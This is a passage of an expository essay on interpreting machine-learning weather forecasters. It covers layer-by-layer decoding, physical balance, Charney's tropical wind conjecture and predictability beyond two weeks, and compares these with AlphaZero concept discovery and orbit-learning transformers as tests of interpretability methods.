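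|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 3,100 km | 560 km | 800 km | 580 km |
| Aurora | 1,500 km | 370 km | 560 km | 110 km |
| ArchesWeather | 3,300 km | 1,600 km | 2,200 km | 1,100 km |

The typical wavelength shrinks in every case, though by only about a quarter for GraphCast's wind. Aurora's figures may exaggerate the effect, because its late layers can add a fine checkerboard pattern caused by the network's design. The weather quantities also improve in a similar order in all three networks: pressure and height are good early, while humidity improves most in the last layers.

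The method itself could produce some of this order. A translator trained on squared error reproduces only the part of the final state that it can predict. If the hidden state after layer 2 determines half the variance of a small pattern, the translated version will have half the variance, or about 70% of the strength. Large patterns are easier to predict and keep almost all of their strength. The decoded maps would then start smooth and gain detail even if the layers worked on all scales at once.

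This can't be the whole explanation, because Craig and colleagues measured the scale of the corrections directly in the hidden states of three versions of GraphCast and found the same order.

Beylich and colleagues point out that the training score is a simpler explanation. Correcting an error of 30 metres reduces the squared error by 900, and correcting one of 4 metres reduces it by only 16, so a network should deal with the large patterns first. But the score measures only the finished forecast, so it does not directly reward any order of work. The order might instead reflect a physical dependence, since a network cannot place a front correctly until it has computed the position of the surrounding low-pressure system. Training a network with a score that weights every scale equally would help separate these explanations. If the order disappeared, the score would be the likely cause.

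### Too much balance or too little detail

Intermediate decoding also lets researchers check the physical balance of each layer's map, but the result depends on what they compare the maps with. The same issue arose in an earlier dispute about finished forecasts, in which Bonavita split Pangu-Weather's wind into the geostrophic part, which the pressure pattern accounts for, and the ageostrophic remainder. The ratio of average ageostrophic to average geostrophic wind strength would be zero in perfect balance. The real atmosphere is never perfectly balanced, and its ageostrophic wind makes air converge and rise, which produces much of the rain.

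Pangu-Weather's ratio was smaller than ERA5's and shrank further over five days, while the ratio in ECMWF's physics-based model stayed close to ERA5's. Pangu-Weather's winds were therefore too close to balance. The vertical motion that Bonavita calculated from these winds was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts with the same grid spacing. Bonavita interpreted the shrinking ratio as a growing inconsistency between winds and heights.

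Blurring can produce the same symptom. Pangu-Weather's grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, but Bonavita found that its forecasts lacked energy at wavelengths below roughly 500 to 700 kilometres. Ageostrophic wind is concentrated at small scales, so removing small scales lowers the ratio. Suppose that large patterns contribute 10 metres per second of geostrophic wind and 1.5 of ageostrophic wind, and that small ones contribute 2 and 1.5. If one simply adds the contributions, the ratio is

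(1.5 + 1.5) ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.25

Halving the small patterns gives 2.25 ÷ 11, or about 0.20. The ratio falls by almost a fifth, even though wind and pressure are related exactly as before at each scale.

This is why Beylich and colleagues smoothed ERA5 before comparing it with the networks. They reduced its energy at each wavelength to match the network's forecast. The adjustment mattered most for ArchesWeather, whose ratio was about 0.1 below that of the original ERA5 but nearly matched that of the smoothed version.

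The adjusted comparison tests only whether winds and heights fit together at the scales the forecast retains. A forecaster who wants to know where air will rise still lacks the finer detail. The result doesn't directly overturn Bonavita's, because Beylich and colleagues tested single steps of 6 or 24 hours in three other networks, whereas Bonavita followed Pangu-Weather for five days and used averages from only three days in September 2023. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's geostrophic error was larger than ERA5's, not smaller, so even the direction of the difference seems to depend on how one measures it.

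The detail in a sharper forecast can still be wrong. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* reports that GenCast and similar networks have a systematic, noise-like bias at scales of tens to hundreds of kilometres.

### Balance from layer to layer

Beylich and colleagues measured the same ratio in the maps they had decoded after each layer. At wavelengths above about 2,000 kilometres, the ratio was 0.2 or less from the start in GraphCast and Aurora. In ArchesWeather it began at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the last group of layers. At shorter wavelengths, the ratio fell by about 30% across the networks' layers and ended close to ERA5's value. Beylich and colleagues infer that large-scale balance is intrinsic to the forecast and not a correction that later layers make.

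GraphCast's balance may come mostly from its input, which is already nearly balanced, because the network predicts only a change to that input. A network that predicted no change would match ERA5's ratio. ArchesWeather also predicts a change, but over a whole day, so its first estimate can disturb the balance more. Aurora predicts the complete new state, so its result is better evidence, though its input is balanced too.

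By the same reasoning, the small-scale result implies that the first decoded change in GraphCast and ArchesWeather made the small scales less balanced than they were in the input, and that later layers corrected this. Either the network or the translator could have caused the initial loss of balance.

Checking only the predicted changes would avoid the problem. The geostrophic formula is linear, so a predicted change in height should come with the change in wind that the formula gives for the slope of that height change. Beylich and colleagues have released the decoded maps for one forecast, so other researchers could start with those. GraphCast did poorly when Diggikar and colleagues overwrote its temperatures. This is another reason for caution, because a network can preserve a balance in its input without being able to restore a broken one.

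Intermediate decoding could also show whether the strengthened Hurricane Ida was balanced as soon as MacMillan and Ouellette changed the cyclone feature. But the translators were trained only on unaltered hidden states, so researchers would first have to check that they work on altered ones.

### The layers as a physical system

Craig and colleagues' free-energy hypothesis about what the layers do starts from the similarity between networks. At day five, the errors of different learned forecasters correlate more strongly with one another than with those of physics-based models. This suggests that the networks share a description of the atmosphere, although shared training data could also explain the correlation.

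The theory begins with the rule that each layer adds a correction to the hidden state. It has the same form as the rule by which a physics-based model steps forward in time. With very many layers and very small corrections, it would become a differential equation:

dXₙ/ds = v(X₁, X₂, …, X_N, s)

Xₙ is the hidden state at node n, v is its rate of change, and s measures depth in the network, not time in the atmosphere.

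Each layer applies the same calculation at every node, so Craig and colleagues treat the hidden states as the positions of identical particles. The particles influence one another over long distances, like those in a thin plasma, instead of colliding like those in an ordinary gas. The researchers note in their workshop slides that mathematicians have proved this only for certain simplified networks.

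They then argue that training favours direct routes from the first hidden state to the last, a step that they label "not rigorous". If it holds, the particles should move downhill on a free energy of the form

F = interactions between pairs + preferences of single particles + a term that favours spreading out

The corrections should shrink as the particles approach the minimum. Craig and colleagues also assume that the largest corrections belong to the largest weather patterns. This leads to the testable prediction that early layers should work on large scales and later layers on small ones. Both GraphCast and Aurora fit this prediction.

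The test is weak because the training score or the dependence of fine detail on large patterns could also produce the same order. Some of Beylich and colleagues' results also fit the theory poorly. In Aurora, the corrections grow again at the start of each group of layers and at one point return to larger scales, which does not look like a steady descent to one minimum. The theory also covers only the layers between the encoder and decoder, although a good part of the forecast can be decoded before those layers.

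GraphCast's nodes are not quite identical particles either. Only some have long-range links, and the features tied to the mesh show that this affects their hidden states. Each layer also has its own parameters. If the free energy can differ from layer to layer, the theory rules out much less than it would if all layers shared the same one.

The comparison of GraphCast's hidden states with Aurora's also rests on little data. The preliminary scores were 0.5 at one location south of Ireland and 0.8 at one in the Gulf of Guinea, both in January 2020. Different versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 when compared with one another.

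The theory makes a more specific prediction. When a particle moves straight downhill on an energy surface, nudging its first coordinate changes its speed along the second exactly as much as nudging the second changes its speed along the first. Researchers can calculate both effects in GraphCast, but the equality holds only in suitable coordinates, which they would have to identify independently. Large differences between the two effects would count against the theory, and the order of scales could not produce the equality by itself.

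### What a complete account would require

Nobody appears to have traced a weather forecast from input to output through identified features. Beylich and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate decoding does not connect the changing forecast to the network's learned parameters, and they add in their slides that the method gives no direct access to interpretable features. Kasteleyn and Lucic traced Aurora's hidden states back to regions of the input but did not identify the features in between. MacMillan and Ouellette changed one feature in one layer. Other researchers have matched features in deeper layers to a cyclone's position six hours ahead, but have not shown how one layer's features produce the next layer's.

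The missing account would describe what researchers call a circuit, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines as a part of the network, with its connections, that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers often test a circuit by holding the rest of the network at constant values and checking whether the behaviour still occurs.

The movement of a cyclone over six hours would be a manageable example of how the layers build a forecast. An explanation would have to identify the features that represent the storm's position and the surrounding wind that carries it, then show how the network combines them into a new position. It would have to include the encoder and decoder, since they may compute part of the movement.

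The main test is activation patching, in which researchers replace chosen hidden values with values from another run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect as

effect = M(original forecast) − M(forecast with the replaced values)

where M is any single number that summarises the forecast, such as how far the storm moves. Suppose that a storm moves 216 kilometres in the original forecast, and 108 kilometres when researchers halve the surrounding wind in the input. They then copy the supposed wind feature from the original run into the slow-wind run. If the storm now moves 190 kilometres, the feature has restored 82 of the missing 108 kilometres, or about three-quarters.

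*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence as a combination of results, so one successful patch would not be enough. The results are that patching restores the behaviour, removing the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects hold for new examples. For the cyclone, the new examples should include storms in other oceans and both hemispheres. Weather suits such tests because researchers can change the wind, adjust the pressure to match, and predict how far the storm should travel. In language models, it is harder to change one fact in the input by a known amount and calculate what the output should be.

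GraphCast's links would still need attention. Each of the 327,660 links carries a list of 512 numbers, as each node does, so the links hold about 168 million numbers, compared with 21 million at the nodes. Beylich and colleagues could ignore the links because the decoder uses only the nodes, but later layers use both. MacMillan and Ouellette say a more complete account would include the links, which they left out partly because of the storage required.

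The other part is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. MacMillan and Ouellette added this remainder back in the Ida experiment. Explaining the forecast in terms of features would require showing that the network still produces it without the remainder, or explaining what the remainder does.

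## Checking a claim that goes beyond what experts know

A complete circuit for a moving cyclone would explain something that meteorologists already understand. But the networks' lead over physics-based models may come from relationships that nobody has written down. For those relationships, researchers have no known answer to check an explanation against, just as in any other field.

### The dilemma of a novel feature

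If a feature matches a known concept, the researcher has recovered something experts already knew. A feature that matches no known concept may be a discovery or an artefact of the network's design, its training data or the method used to find it. Even the features that rise and fall with sea ice, a known quantity, could just be following the season. The new representation of physics that Craig and colleagues propose would be much harder to recognise.

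Chess researchers have faced both sides of the dilemma. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported in 2022 that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had not trained on human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that chess players lack, or the same human concepts in a form that the test could not read.

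In the 2025 preprint *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, Mengaldo argues that such a mismatch can start a scientific inquiry. Researchers first find out which data a network relied on. If experts would have relied on the same data, the network becomes easier to trust. If not, the experts form a hypothesis about why those data matter and test it.

Mengaldo illustrates this with a network that predicts heatwaves in Indochina. The network relied mainly on rising temperatures over the previous two days, with smaller contributions from pressure and water vapour. Experts already knew that these precede heatwaves, so the example confirms existing knowledge without adding to it. ChatGPT wrote the explanation, and Mengaldo says that turning such explanations into usable findings remains an open problem.

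In the preprint, Mengaldo requires that any account of what a network relied on be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts. Mengaldo also assumes that the network has learned causes, but concedes that it may have learned chance correlations instead. Different methods can give different accounts of the same network, and an account may also change with the region or variables chosen.

These requirements do not resolve the dilemma. GraphCast's mesh features stay at the same nodes every time, so an account of them could be accurate and reproducible without describing anything in the atmosphere. Requiring a connection to existing knowledge would help exclude such features, but it could also exclude the most original discoveries.

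### What would count as a discovery

Suppose that a feature becomes active west of some tropical cyclones two days before they strengthen, and that it matches no known precursor. Researchers could test it in four ways:

1. **Derive a new prediction.** Among storms not used to find the feature, those that activate it should strengthen more often than others with equally warm water and similar winds. A feature that only repeats known precursors would fail.
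2. **Test it in a physics-based model.** Researchers could find the weather pattern that activates the feature, add it to the model's starting state and see whether the storm strengthens more than it does after other changes of the same size.
3. **Test it on observations.** Aircraft or satellites should find the pattern in the real air ahead of such storms. Reanalysis is a weaker check, because the network trained on it.
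4. **See whether experts can learn and use it.** Forecasters who have studied examples should recognise new cases and make better forecasts with this knowledge than without it.

*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) is an example of the second test. It used the FuXi network to find the small changes in starting weather that would most alter a typhoon's track over five days. The changes developed in much the same way in WRF, a physics-based model, so their effect was not just a quirk of FuXi. A failure to reproduce a relationship in a physics-based model would be harder to interpret, because the relationship might involve clouds or turbulence, which such models represent only by approximate formulas.

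The fourth test measures whether a discovery is useful to people rather than whether it is true. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that people will preserve a machine's strategy only if they can recognise it as better, learn it and pass it on. It says this has not happened with AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein shapes are excellent but have not given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

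### Charney's conjecture

The experiment in which Diggikar and colleagues fed correct temperatures into four networks bears on whether temperatures can determine the winds in the tropics, which is still unsettled. Charney's group concluded in 1969 that they can, but the NASA experiment of 2000 called this into doubt. In 1977 Ghil and colleagues supported Charney's conclusion by showing that, in a simplified set of equations, the pressure field and its history fix the wind at any latitude if the flow meets certain conditions. Milton Halem worked on the 1969 and 2000 studies and on Diggikar's 2026 study.

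Diggikar and colleagues say that two of their networks confirm Charney's conjecture. At 2 degrees north, the correct temperatures reduced the error in the west–east wind at 500 hectopascals by 52% in Aurora, 31% in Prithvi WxC and 6% in FourCastNet V2. In GraphCast, the error grew by 8.5%.

The disagreement between networks does not refute the claim. Charney conjectured that temperatures contain enough information to recover the winds, so a single method that recovers them would support the conjecture, however many others fail. The more important question is whether Aurora and Prithvi WxC really recovered the winds.

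Part of the improvement could have a simpler cause. After a network has run freely for 30 days, its forecast is unrelated to the real weather. If both vary around the same average with variance σ², the typical error is √(2σ²), or 1.41σ. Always predicting the average wind, with no information about the day's weather, would give an error of σ, which is 29% smaller. Prithvi WxC's 31% improvement is only slightly larger.

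Aurora's 52% is well above this figure, but the free run may also have drifted away from the correct average. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine networks for a year and found that runs commonly drifted, blew up or lost the seasons. Correct temperatures could restore the correct average wind without revealing the wind on a particular day. Diggikar and colleagues' maps show that the average wind errors shrank in Aurora, Prithvi WxC and FourCastNet V2. Correlating the networks' daily departures from the average wind with the real ones would show how much they had recovered beyond the average.

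A further experiment gives another reason for doubt. In Charney's model, temperatures near the equator had to be accurate to about 0.25 °C before the winds improved appreciably. Diggikar and colleagues repeated their test with random temperature errors of typically 0.7 to 2 °C, depending on height. Prithvi WxC's improvement at 2 degrees north fell only from 31% to 27%, and FourCastNet V2's rose slightly. The networks were therefore less sensitive to temperature errors than Charney's model, even though their results support the conclusion drawn from it.

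The random errors changed every six hours, so a network could have averaged some of them away. Lehmann and colleagues found that networks that remain stable over long runs also remove noise from their inputs. A network might recognise the general temperature pattern despite the errors and output the winds that usually accompany it. This would be useful, but it would not show that the temperatures determine the winds through the equations of motion.

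The study is therefore evidence mainly about networks. Its target winds came from the same reanalyses on which the networks had trained, and in the tropics those winds depend heavily on a physics-based model. That model may have estimated some of the winds from temperature measurements, and the networks could have learned to do the same by imitating it. Diggikar and colleagues planned to insert temperatures from a different reanalysis, which would have tested whether the networks relied on familiarity with their training data, but they do not report the results.

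All the runs also began on 1 February 2023. A stronger study would use many starting dates and compare the recovered winds with tropical balloon measurements kept out of the reanalysis. Repeating the experiment in a modern physics-based model would show whether the disagreement between 1969 and 2000 came from the atmosphere or the older models.

### The limit of predictability

A second claim challenges the view that detailed forecasts are impossible beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for starting states from which GraphCast would forecast the real weather much further ahead. They ran the network from an ERA5 state, compared the forecast with what happened and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They then adjusted all the numbers at once:

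new starting state = old starting state − step size × (change in error per unit change in the starting state)

They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones. The method tests whether a good starting state exists. It cannot produce a real forecast, because it uses knowledge of the later weather.

The search reduced forecast error for all 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. At ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days and were measurably better than ordinary forecasts for 33 days. The search changed the starting states by about as much as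 a typical analysis error.

Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least this long. In their view, fast-growing errors in small-scale weather have little effect on large patterns, and the lack of a butterfly effect in the networks is not necessarily a fault.

But a starting state found in hindsight can reproduce events that nobody could have predicted. Take a number between 0 and 1, write down "heads" if it is at least 0.5 and "tails" if it is not, then double it and drop any whole part. Starting from 0.6875, the sequence of numbers is

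0.6875, 0.375, 0.75, 0.5

which gives heads, tails, heads, heads. For any series of coin tosses, there is a starting number that reproduces it. Finding that number afterwards does not make coins predictable, because the rule turns ever finer digits of the starting number into later results.

GraphCast is less flexible than this rule, but it also amplifies small differences. Vonich and Hakim found that the difference between nearby GraphCast forecasts doubled each day from about day three. By day 30 it has doubled 27 times, which makes it about 134 million times larger. Adjustments too small for any instrument to measure can therefore produce very different forecasts for the fourth week.

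It is hard to judge whether the search had enough freedom to do this. The search adjusted about 10.8 million numbers to match 64 times as many in the 32-day runs, but that ratio overstates the constraint. Weather at neighbouring places and times is so similar that the number of independent values to match is far smaller.

When Vonich and Hakim fitted forecasts to only 14 days of weather, the forecasts remained better than ordinary ones until about day 30. The fit itself could explain the skill after day 14. It kept the forecasts close to the real weather until then, and afterwards they lost accuracy much as an ordinary forecast does from a few days after its start.

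### Whether the search exploited GraphCast's errors

Small, carefully chosen changes to the input, known as adversarial attacks, can mislead many neural networks. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes such changes to the starting weather that push a network's forecast towards an event the attacker chooses. Vonich and Hakim's search might similarly have found changes that exploit GraphCast's faults instead of correcting errors in ERA5.

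Vonich and Hakim reply that attacks try to increase a network's error, while their method reduces it. This is not a strong defence, since the attack in *Forecasting Fails* also reduces the difference between the forecast and a target, although its target is false weather. Vonich and Hakim add that the error in their search always reached a floor, which ten times as many rounds hardly lowered, and that an attack would be unlikely to keep a forecast accurate through 56 successive steps. A direct control would be to fit GraphCast to weather that did not follow, such as the same weeks of another year. If changes of similar size let GraphCast follow the wrong year for a month, its success in following the right year would be little evidence about the atmosphere.

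Their best evidence comes from the average of all the changes. This average strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles and sinks in the subtropics. Independent measurements from weather balloons suggest that ERA5 underestimates the poleward flow. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, so a correction towards the balloon measurements is a notable success. But adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2% over 30 days. Almost all the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which the balloon evidence does not test.

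The adjusted starting states also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, reducing squared error four days ahead by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two starting times and lacks some of the variables, so it could not have benefited fully. Even so, the gap suggests that many of the changes compensated for faults in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this by leaving the starting state alone and adjusting the network. For each table of parameters W in GraphCast's 16 processing layers, they trained a small correction:

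corrected W = W + c × B × A

A and B are much smaller tables, and c is a fixed scale. The smallest version that covered all 16 layers had only 90,112 adjustable numbers. Across 36 dates in 2017, it reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as changing the starting state did. A close fit to the later weather therefore can't show whether the original error was in the starting state or in the network.

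The researchers then adjusted the starting state and GraphCast's parameters together, using Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both networks. If it helped only GraphCast, they changed GraphCast's parameters instead. Without this check, the new starting states reduced the error in the 500-hectopascal height by 79% in GraphCast and 14% in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31% and 21%. Adding the parameter changes brought GraphCast's reduction back up to 75%.

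This suggests that more than half of GraphCast's apparent gain from better starting states came from compensating for its own errors. The remaining changes are more plausibly corrections to ERA5, but the two networks may share faults because both were trained on it. Pangu-Weather is also no longer an independent check, because the search used its results on the same dates. A physics-based model that was not used in the search would be a better check.

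In a last experiment, the researchers fitted a separate correction to GraphCast for each day of a ten-day forecast. This reduced the error further, but they acknowledge that using separate daily corrections makes overfitting to one particular course of the weather more plausible. Vonich and Hakim now say that this casts doubt on their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result. It is still unclear whether the atmosphere is predictable for a month, even though GraphCast can be made to follow the weather for that long.

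### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In chess, researchers have pursued a claim of this kind to the point where experts learned from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players do not in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's hidden states along the continuation it preferred with those along the continuations it rejected. They looked for directions that involved as few entries of the hidden state as possible and were consistently more active along the preferred continuation. They treated each direction as a candidate concept, and used positions where it distinguished the preferred continuation from the rejected ones as examples of that concept.

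They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. The student trained on some of the examples and took a test on others, and the researchers compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check that the rest were new, they tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in the network's hidden states for two sets of games:

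novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this value was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles covering three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. The largest individual gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

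Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the numbers are small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too low, because any whole-number changes that fit the published counts would give one of at least 0.3. With a standard error that large, the gain would probably still be real, but much less certain.

The cause of the grandmasters' gain is also uncertain. They may have learned to look for strange moves in general, as the researchers acknowledge. Unlike the student networks, they had no comparison group to test for this. Teaching other grandmasters with random AlphaZero positions would have shown whether the particular concepts mattered.

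Nobody has fully described the concepts in words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, then moves the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen immediately. The weakness later justifies sacrificing the queen. Players know each of these ideas separately, and the researchers think the combination is new. They admit it is unclear what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept.

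Weather researchers could borrow much of this design. They could give an unexplained feature's activation to a simple forecasting program and test whether the program predicts new storms better with that feature than with a random direction. Cheon's use of autoencoder features to predict daily uncertainty was a step towards this. If the feature passed, they could teach it to forecasters. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether people understand a machine's concept by asking them to predict its value on new examples. Forecasters could study maps labelled with the feature's activation, then estimate it on unlabelled ones.

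Success would show that the forecasters had understood the feature, but not that it describes the atmosphere. People could learn to recognise GraphCast's mesh pattern, for example. To show that a feature describes the atmosphere, the forecasters would also have to predict real storms better than colleagues who had spent the same time studying a different feature.

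## What follows for capable systems in domains without equations

If weather researchers find a feature they do not understand, they can test it on next season's storms. Developers of more general AI systems often have no such check. The argument's fifth premise is that what researchers learn about interpretation methods from weather models will still hold for those systems. Judging this premise requires comparing weather with other domains where researchers have tested the methods against known answers.

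### Where else researchers know the answer

Researchers can check an explanation of a network most reliably when the network's algorithm was chosen in advance. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, directly into the parameters of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that researchers trained to follow chosen steps. Because these networks are trained rather than compiled, their parameters are more like those of ordinary networks. In both cases, researchers can compare an explanation with the steps the network takes, whereas with a weather network they can compare it only with how the atmosphere behaves.

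Board games are closer to weather, because a simple program can work out where every piece stands after any series of moves. Researchers therefore know what a network would need to track, though not how it does so. Biologists can measure a protein's shape in the laboratory and compare it with the prediction of a network such as AlphaFold. They also know the physics of the atoms, but computing how a whole protein folds usually takes too long. Language models are the hardest case, because researchers can check individual facts but have no theory of which word should come next.

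| Test case | What researchers know | Did the network learn from data in the ordinary way? | Does it exceed experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted algorithms (Tracr, InterpBench) | The network's own algorithm | No | No |
| Board games (Othello, chess) | The domain: rules and positions | Yes | AlphaZero does; small Othello networks do not |
| Planetary orbits | The domain: an exact law | Yes, from simulations | No |
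| Proteins (AlphaFold) | The domain, in part: measured shapes and atomic physics | Yes | Yes, at predicting shapes |
| Language models | Individual facts, and any flaw that researchers planted | Yes | On many tasks |
| Weather | The domain: well for large-scale winds, less well for clouds | Yes, from data made partly with a physics-based model | Yes, by about a day of lead time |

None of these cases combines a known algorithm, ordinary training and performance beyond the experts. Tracr's networks are unusually tidy, so a method that works on them could fail on GraphCast, which is as untidy as other trained networks. GraphCast's algorithm, however, is not known.

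Planetary orbits are a useful simpler case. The law governing them is a single short equation, the simulated data follow it exactly, and several groups have argued over whether a network learned it.

### Good orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star and one to ten planets, and only the star's gravity acted on the planets. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins and trained the network to predict the next bin in the series. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

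The researchers then asked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

F is the force between the planet and the star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this law should need very little further training to output forces. Vafa and colleagues further trained their network on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

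In a larger test, they trained the network to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its answers. Five samples of its answers gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

As a control, the researchers applied the same search to a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it could find the law when the predictions followed it.

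Vafa and colleagues also trained the network on 100 small datasets, each with a different made-up quantity calculated from the true state of the planets. If the network used that state, it should have given similar answers for planets in similar states, but it often did not. They conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that do not generalise. Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly when asked to fill in missing forces, although the prompt did not label the numbers as forces.

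The five different formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. The five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and one network produced all the answers. Probably no short formula fitted those answers, and the search returned a different poor fit each time. The comparison with the simple program was also uneven, because the program was given each planet's mass. The network could not infer the mass from positions, since a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues showed the network two force values from each test system, but it would have had to memorize which values belonged to which system. The network also failed the test on our own solar system, where rescaling the forces within each orbit removed this problem.

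Two groups disputed the conclusion in 2026. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the further training destroyed what it was meant to measure. They left the original network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its hidden states. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's output correlated with the true force at 0.91. After further training of the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. The data for that training included stars of only one mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance.

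A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to recover. However, the reported baselines do not include an untrained network, and a probe cannot show that the network uses the force to predict orbits. Internò and colleagues also found that further training can create false successes. On simulated supernovae, which their networks forecast badly, a probe for the total internal energy had an average error of 140%. Further training cut this to 18%, apparently by teaching the network the answer.

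In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to dividing the coordinates into bins. The original network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and learned this only roughly. They trained new transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added to keep long forecasts stable, and varied how many past positions each one could use. When a network could use 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its hidden states almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, the reverse was true. The networks that could use more past positions made better predictions.

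The result for two positions follows almost automatically from accurate prediction. Over a short step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (length of step)²

The network receives two of these positions and outputs the third, so simple arithmetic on its input and output gives the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A nearly perfect force probe therefore confirms that the network predicts well but adds little evidence about how it does so.

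The result for 100 positions matters more for weather. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and continuing an ellipse correctly predicts a planet's path. A researcher who checked the network only for forces would have judged it a failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues recognised the ellipses because Kepler's laws are also textbook knowledge. If GraphCast contained an equally good but new description of the atmosphere, researchers would have no such knowledge to help them recognise it.

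### Why failure counts for more than success

A method that gives wrong answers where the right ones are known is unlikely to be reliable where they are not. Success is weaker evidence, because an unreliable method may pass an easy test. Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that a method is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that a reliable method passes a certain weather test 95% of the time. An unreliable one passes 50% of the time, because storms are large, recur every year and stand out in the input. After a pass, the probability that the method is reliable is

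0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

and after a failure it is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

Good controls make a pass stronger evidence that a method is reliable. If the method is initially as likely to be reliable as not, a reliable method passes 95% of the time, and comparisons with untrained networks and random directions reduce an unreliable method's chance of passing to 10%, then a pass raises the probability that the method is reliable to 0.95 ÷ 1.05, or about 90%.

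Researchers learn much less from a method's failure when they have compared the network with the wrong answer. A network trained on coarse data may have learned laws for averages that differ from the textbook equations, and the orbit network may have learned ellipses. If a reliable method failed 40% of the time for such reasons, a failure in the original example would leave the probability that the method is reliable at 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 44%, close to its starting value.

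A technique that clearly fails on weather networks may still work on other systems. The logit lens, which directly decodes hidden states from intermediate layers, works badly on weather networks, yet researchers use it on language models. The failure shows that the technique does not work on every network. Whether it fails on a particular language model depends on whether that model has the same underlying problem, such as hidden states that drift away from the kind the decoder was trained on.

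Sparse autoencoders have failed a test of this kind for a reason that probably does carry over. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial hidden states of 100 numbers, each state the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features to look for. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, which MacMillan and Ouellette used on GraphCast, recovered 43%.

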